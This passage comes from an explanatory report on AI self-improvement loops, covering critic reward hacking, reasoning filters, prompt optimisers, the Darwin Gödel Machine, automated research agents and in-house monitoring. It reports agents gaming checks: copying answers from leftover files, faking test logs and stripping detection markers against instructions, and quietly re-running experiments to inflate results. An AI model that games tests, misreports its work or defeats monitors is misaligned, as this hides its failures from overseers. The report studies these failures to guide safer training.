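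A new search still found texts that the retrained critics approved in 8.75% to 31% of cases. The policy did not collapse onto any of these texts during the experiment, but a longer run or a more capable policy might find them. The training runs also used only one pairing of policy and critic.

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes several other repairs, some of which researchers tested only outside training.

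| Safeguard | Cost | Result | Tested in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small AI model rechecks answers that a rule rejected | 6% more time per step | 2.6 to 2.8 points higher | Yes |
| An AI critic supplements a rule-based checker | 25.7% more training time | 2.3 points higher | Yes |
| Retraining a critic to reject answers that break off early | Retraining the critic | Approval of answers without content falls to 0.1% | No |
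| Closing loopholes in graders for AI agents | Separate work for each environment | Exploits fall from 6.5% to 0.8% | No |
| Lowering the scores of answers with internal signs of hacking | Access to the model's internal activity | Hacking falls from 99.9% to 24.9% | Yes, for one exploit |

The methods in the first two rows mainly recover correct answers that rules reject. The critic they add can produce false positives, and the study behind the first row doesn't report how many. In the last row, the policy could overwrite the program that graded it. After the intervention, the policy still solved only 12.0% of the coding problems, up from 1.2%.

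### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Training a model on its own solutions can go wrong even when the final answers are right, because two mistakes in a solution may cancel out. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) tested a filter to remove such solutions. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems, then trained on those that passed the filter. Before training, the model solved 80.5% of the test problems.

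| Solutions kept for training | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random solution per problem | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Those with the majority answer | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Those with the correct answer | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Those with the correct answer and sound reasoning | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The strictest filter recalculates the arithmetic it finds in the text, looks for quantities that change without explanation, and rejects impossible results such as a negative number of people. It discarded 34% of the solutions that reached the correct answer. The extra checks take about ten minutes of processor time per round, which is negligible, but the filter still needs the correct answer to every problem.

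The filter doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. It passes a solution if at least 80% of the calculations it recognises are right, so one in five may be wrong, and it can't check arithmetic written out in words. Zhang also didn't compare it with discarding a random third of the correct solutions, so some of the gain may come from training on fewer examples per round. The result is promising for arithmetic, where a program can recalculate the steps, but a program can't check an essay's argument that way.

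### What to measure during training

The reward can rise because the policy is exploiting the critic, so Gupta and Joshi recommend also tracking a reward based on the ground truth and measuring both of the critic's error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. For long runs, it makes sense to repeat the measurement in between.

A sample of answers is enough for this. Suppose a critic accepts 600 of the policy's latest 1,000 answers, and reviewers check a random 100 of the accepted answers and 100 of the rejected ones. They find that 30 of the accepted answers are wrong and 10 of the rejected ones are correct. Scaled up, these counts suggest that the critic accepted about 180 wrong answers and rejected 360, a false positive rate of 33%. It accepted about 420 correct answers and rejected 40, a false negative rate of 9%. J is therefore about 0.58, and a clear drop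 in the next measurement would be a warning.

Finding rare exploits requires larger samples. If 1% of accepted answers rely on a trick, reviewers have to read about 300 accepted answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

In Egashira and colleagues' runs with alternating checkers, accuracy recovered even though the faulty checker's false positive rate still climbed to 100% in most cases. A developer who watched only accuracy would not have noticed that this checker no longer contributed anything.

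Average accuracy also hides problems that the policy has stopped solving, as it did in majority-vote training. To find them, a developer can have the policy attempt each problem in a fixed set several times at regular intervals, and count those it used to solve but no longer does. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, as a sign of healthy training.

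Finally, a developer needs a held-out set of questions that the loop never uses. Even if the questions are kept out of the training data, they become part of the loop if the developer uses them to choose the critic's instructions or decide when to stop. Suppose someone saves 20 versions of a policy, all with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests each on 100 questions. If chance affects each result independently, the best version will typically score about 59%. The developer should therefore use one set of questions for decisions during training and another for the final measurement. The final set should also be newer than the model, which is why Zhu and Kang included the 2025 AIME.

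AI models can help find reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi mention an auditing agent that, without access to the critic, flagged all six hacked runs in one study. In another study, a detector that compared ten attempts by a coding agent reached a macro-F1 of only 0.63, and its scores for semantic hacks were between 0 and 0.4. Such a detector can suggest which answers people should read first.

### Is there a minimum dose?

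No experiment has established a minimum amount of outside checking that a developer could apply to a new task. The amounts that worked were one proof attempt per problem, true answers for 20% to 40% of the problems, and a correct checker on 10% to 50% of the steps. These amounts aren't directly comparable, because a true answer to a problem settles all the policy's attempts at it, whereas a proof attempt settles at most one candidate.

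In all the experiments, the amount of outside checking needed depends on what happens without it. A few trusted verdicts are enough if the critic's errors leave the policy without a useful signal, but many more are needed if the policy learns something wrong from those errors. Dropping doubtful problems reduces the need for labels because it leaves fewer false rewards for true ones to outweigh. But the policy can't learn from the dropped problems, which may include the ones a developer most wants it to solve.

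The evidence comes from small models on tasks with definite answers. The experiments on the amount of checking trained policies with at most 8 billion weights, all on mathematics or arithmetic. In the wider literature that Gupta and Joshi survey, trained policies rarely exceed 32 billion weights. For essays, medical advice or research plans, trusted verdicts would have to come from people, and none of these experiments measured how many such verdicts a loop needs. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies on checking the work of AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps before anyone can judge the result.

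## What happens when the loop rewrites prompts, code and research?

A loop can improve an AI system without changing a model's weights. Developers now let models rewrite another model's instructions, edit the software around it, or run experiments that shape its successor. A model still proposes changes and the loop keeps the ones that score well, but there are far fewer evaluations to guide the selection.

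R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million verdicts, so a single mistake hardly mattered unless it was part of a pattern. A loop that rewrites a prompt may test each version on 20 cases, and a research project may get one verdict after a week of work. In either case, a single wrong verdict can decide what the system does next. But a person can read a prompt or a program and see what has changed, which is rarely possible with billions of weights.

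### An optimiser that deleted the rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops in a company for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. In the code loop, a critic rated programs from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. A second model, the optimiser, rewrote the critic's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The loop measured success by the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the critic's ratings and the reference ratings.

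In an early version, the optimiser replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The critic then wrote prose without ratings, so the software that read the ratings failed and silently entered a 3 for every quality. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop chose the version without a rubric as its best.

For example, suppose experts rate five programs 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient critic rates them 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The critic's mean absolute error is 1.4. Rating every program 3 would lower the error to 0.8, but it wouldn't show which programs are better. Measuring whether better programs get higher ratings would have revealed this problem.

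In another case, the ground truth was wrong. A program that turned human reviewers' comments into labels marked a contract as compliant whenever it didn't find a certain piece of text. It gave that label to an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent under test correctly reported the missing clauses, but the loop counted this as a mistake, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. When training changes weights, a wrong label on one question often does little damage elsewhere, but here it removed rules that the agent needed for every later contract.

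The optimiser also found exploitable errors without such prompting. One critic favoured explanations that contained certain standard terms, so the optimiser had the agent begin every explanation with them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at spotting faults in contracts.

Some agents found the expected answers in files left over from earlier tests. Agents that did this passed all 47 cases of one test set, compared with 68.1% in a clean environment. Wahi noticed because one case wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. He now adds an impossible case to each test set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

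### Letting mechanical checks overrule the critic

Wahi first tried to improve the code critic by rewording its rubric. With the original wording, the critic's rating matched the reference for 25 of 54 programs. Four revisions produced between 23 and 25 matches. The critic reached 28 when it had to write its reasoning before the score instead of after. Wahi considers this the most effective change, but it added only three matches to the original result. People supplied the reference ratings for only 15 of the 54 programs, and a model tuned to their ratings supplied the rest.

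He then divided the work so that no component could both propose a change and apply it. One model explains why the agent failed certain cases, another drafts a small change to the prompt, and a third, the critic, reviews the draft. None of the three has access to files or tools. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the change, but only after the draft has passed the critic's review and a set of mechanical checks.

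The mechanical checks come first. They limit the number of edits and examples, look for instructions that would make the agent search through files, and confirm that the new prompt still produces output in the required format. The critic can't override a failed check. After a change, the system reruns the tests and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has dropped.

The critic remains in the loop because no fixed rule can distinguish an instruction that states a sound principle from one that describes a single test case. But its approval is unreliable. Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds. In six of those 13, the critic had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%.

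The 13 events don't show how well the safeguards work. They include the deleted rubric, but Wahi writes elsewhere that the early system promoted that version and only a human audit caught it. At least two others seem to have happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the mechanical checks did. Rerunning the tests also can't reveal a wrong label, because a change that matches it raises the pass rate.

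All of this comes from one author, one family of models and internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. Most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and Wahi ran each test once. He found the best evidence of real improvement in a set of 100 cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the cases used for optimisation and 10.5 points on the held-out ones. But only 19 cases were held out, so the second gain amounts to two cases. The report is a useful collection of ways in which such loops fail, but it doesn't establish how often they fail or how much each safeguard helps.

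Running the tests also used most of the tokens. In the run with 100 cases, it took about 45 million tokens, compared with about 15,000 for diagnosing the failures, drafting a change and reviewing it.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

An AI system can also rewrite its own software. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that changes its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic software, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests.

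The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that gives it tools and a way of working. In each round, it selects an agent from an archive and has that agent modify its own software. The language model's weights don't change. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it works. The archive also keeps agents that aren't the best so far, because modifying one of them may eventually lead to a better one. The share of SWE-bench tasks that the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50%.

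A proof would cover every case in its statement, whereas a benchmark covers only the tasks it contains, and some SWE-bench tests accept wrong patches. The benchmark also measures how well an agent solves programming problems, not how well it improves agents. The researchers treat the two as closely related because modifying an agent is itself a programming task. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants. This comes closer to measuring how well an agent improves agents, but it takes longer because the system first has to build and test those descendants.

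The researchers also reported gaming by agents, some of which wrote log entries about tests they had never run. When the researchers began scoring agents on avoiding such entries, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection program relied on, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers could see this because they kept a record of every code change. The agent could defeat the check only because it could edit something the check depended on. Wahi's division of roles is meant to remove that overlap.

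The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how the system maintained the archive or chose which agent to modify next. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems without this limit, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making changes can itself be changed.

### Good criticism that changed nothing

Research is harder to judge than code because there is often no test to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to an agent that had no access to the findings. To get informed verdicts, they had the papers' own authors grade the agent's work.

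The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, graphics processors and $3,000 for model use. They did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, but made little progress on the research questions. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, a reject and a strong reject. The graders criticised the experimental design, unsupported conclusions, and writing so full of qualifications that it obscured the findings. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

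The researchers had also told the agents to review their own drafts using a subordinate agent and several outside AI tools. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent never recommended acceptance in its self-reviews, though it mostly chose "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright. It was therefore stricter than most of the critics in SoundnessBench, which approved the majority of unsound research plans.

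Yet the agents continued with unpromising approaches. When the review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts. They also cited it in their final reports. Neither agent spent even half of its budget, so lack of money wasn't the obstacle.

In reinforcement learning, a low reward changes the policy automatically. An agent that receives a critical review has to decide how to respond, and even if the review is accurate, the agent may correct a sentence when it should abandon the experiment.

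Two papers are a small sample. The graders had also spent months on the same questions and may have preferred approaches similar to their own. But they knew better than an ordinary reviewer what the questions required, and differences in taste are unlikely to explain such low scores.

### Research with a measurable target

Agents have done much better when they could measure their progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave agents ten kinds of unwanted behaviour to reduce, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), for which public benchmarks already existed. The agents proposed training methods and data, trained a model, and tried to improve its scores on several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability.

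The best methods significantly reduced all ten behaviours. The improvement also appeared on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This makes it unlikely that the agents had merely exploited a weakness in the original benchmarks.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. However, the conditions favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their methods in light of results. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas didn't help, so the agents' advantage may lie in trying many variations and keeping what works, a strategy that depends on a trustworthy score.

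Some research on making AI systems safe has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers what could go wrong if agents did this research for the next generation of models. They might fail to find a solution and people would know it, but the paper focuses more on convincing results with a serious error that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then release an unsafe model, believing it was safe. The paper argues for this risk without measuring it, but the approval rates for unsound research plans make it plausible.

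### Rediscovering a training method

A measurable target doesn't ensure honest reporting. In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find a new method that beat a strong baseline.

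Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers corrected for its slower training. Sol seems to have adapted existing methods instead of inventing a new one.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repetitions as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its repetitions out of its write-up. Owen and Bye had to check every claim themselves, which removes part of the benefit of handing over the work.

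Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, also fell short of the original score. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partially reconstructing SDPO, but its write-up didn't acknowledge this. Carrying out a known idea was therefore also difficult. However, the test covers only one method, which was successful enough to be worth copying. Many human projects of the same size would also have failed to match it.

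In December, *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presented a broader test, with 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development. About 60 researchers contributed the tasks for the company Scale AI. Each task has a working baseline, and a hidden test measures how much of the gap between the baseline's score and the best possible score an agent closes. For example, if the baseline solves 11% of problems, the agent solves 74% and the best possible score is 100%, the agent has closed 71% of the gap. The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%. On tasks about pre-training, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

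The hidden test protects the score against lucky selection and favourable write-ups. But the best possible score, such as an error of exactly zero, may be unattainable, so 29.7% doesn't mean that agents do 30% as well as human researchers.

Reading only the finished paper is a weaker safeguard than checking the record of all experiments, which a reviewer needs to find repeated runs like those in Epoch's test. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of 135 AI-written papers examined had defects of scientific integrity.

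### Rating how much of the work Claude leads

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index based on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it completes most of a task from a general request under human supervision. Anthropic describes AL4 tasks as ones that Claude "leads". They made up 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work reached AL5.

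The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages from July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

A model may judge its own family's work too favourably, though Roytburg and colleagues found that some critics were harder on their own answers than on others'. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a greater concern. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with more than twice as much at AL3 as at AL4. If the rating model rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other mistakes, a true AL4 share of 19% would appear as 26%. An error of this size could not explain the rise since February if AL3 work was already common then and Claude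 rated both months the same way.

People outside the company could check the figure by rating a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. They would need the full record of each task, including the corrections people made. At least two people should rate each task, since human raters may also disagree about where supervision ends and close direction begins. With 400 tasks, the estimated share would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The raters would also have to consider work that isn't written down, such as a conversation in which someone decides which experiment to run.

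Even an accurate rating would show only who did the work. Judging its quality requires another measure, such as how much of it the company was still using some months later.

Anthropic may make such a review possible. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. METR (2026), an outside evaluation organisation, has already reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed little risk from automated research, and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

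OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives newer figures that measure agents' success rather than their involvement. It estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

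These are also OpenAI's measurements of its own work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. It also reports that the pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant.

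As agents do more of the work, human attention becomes scarce. Code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company relies heavily on AI critics to supervise its agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August. One monitor checked their actions before they were carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw only the 50 or so with the highest priority. A kind of mistake that the monitors consistently misjudge is unlikely to be among those 50.
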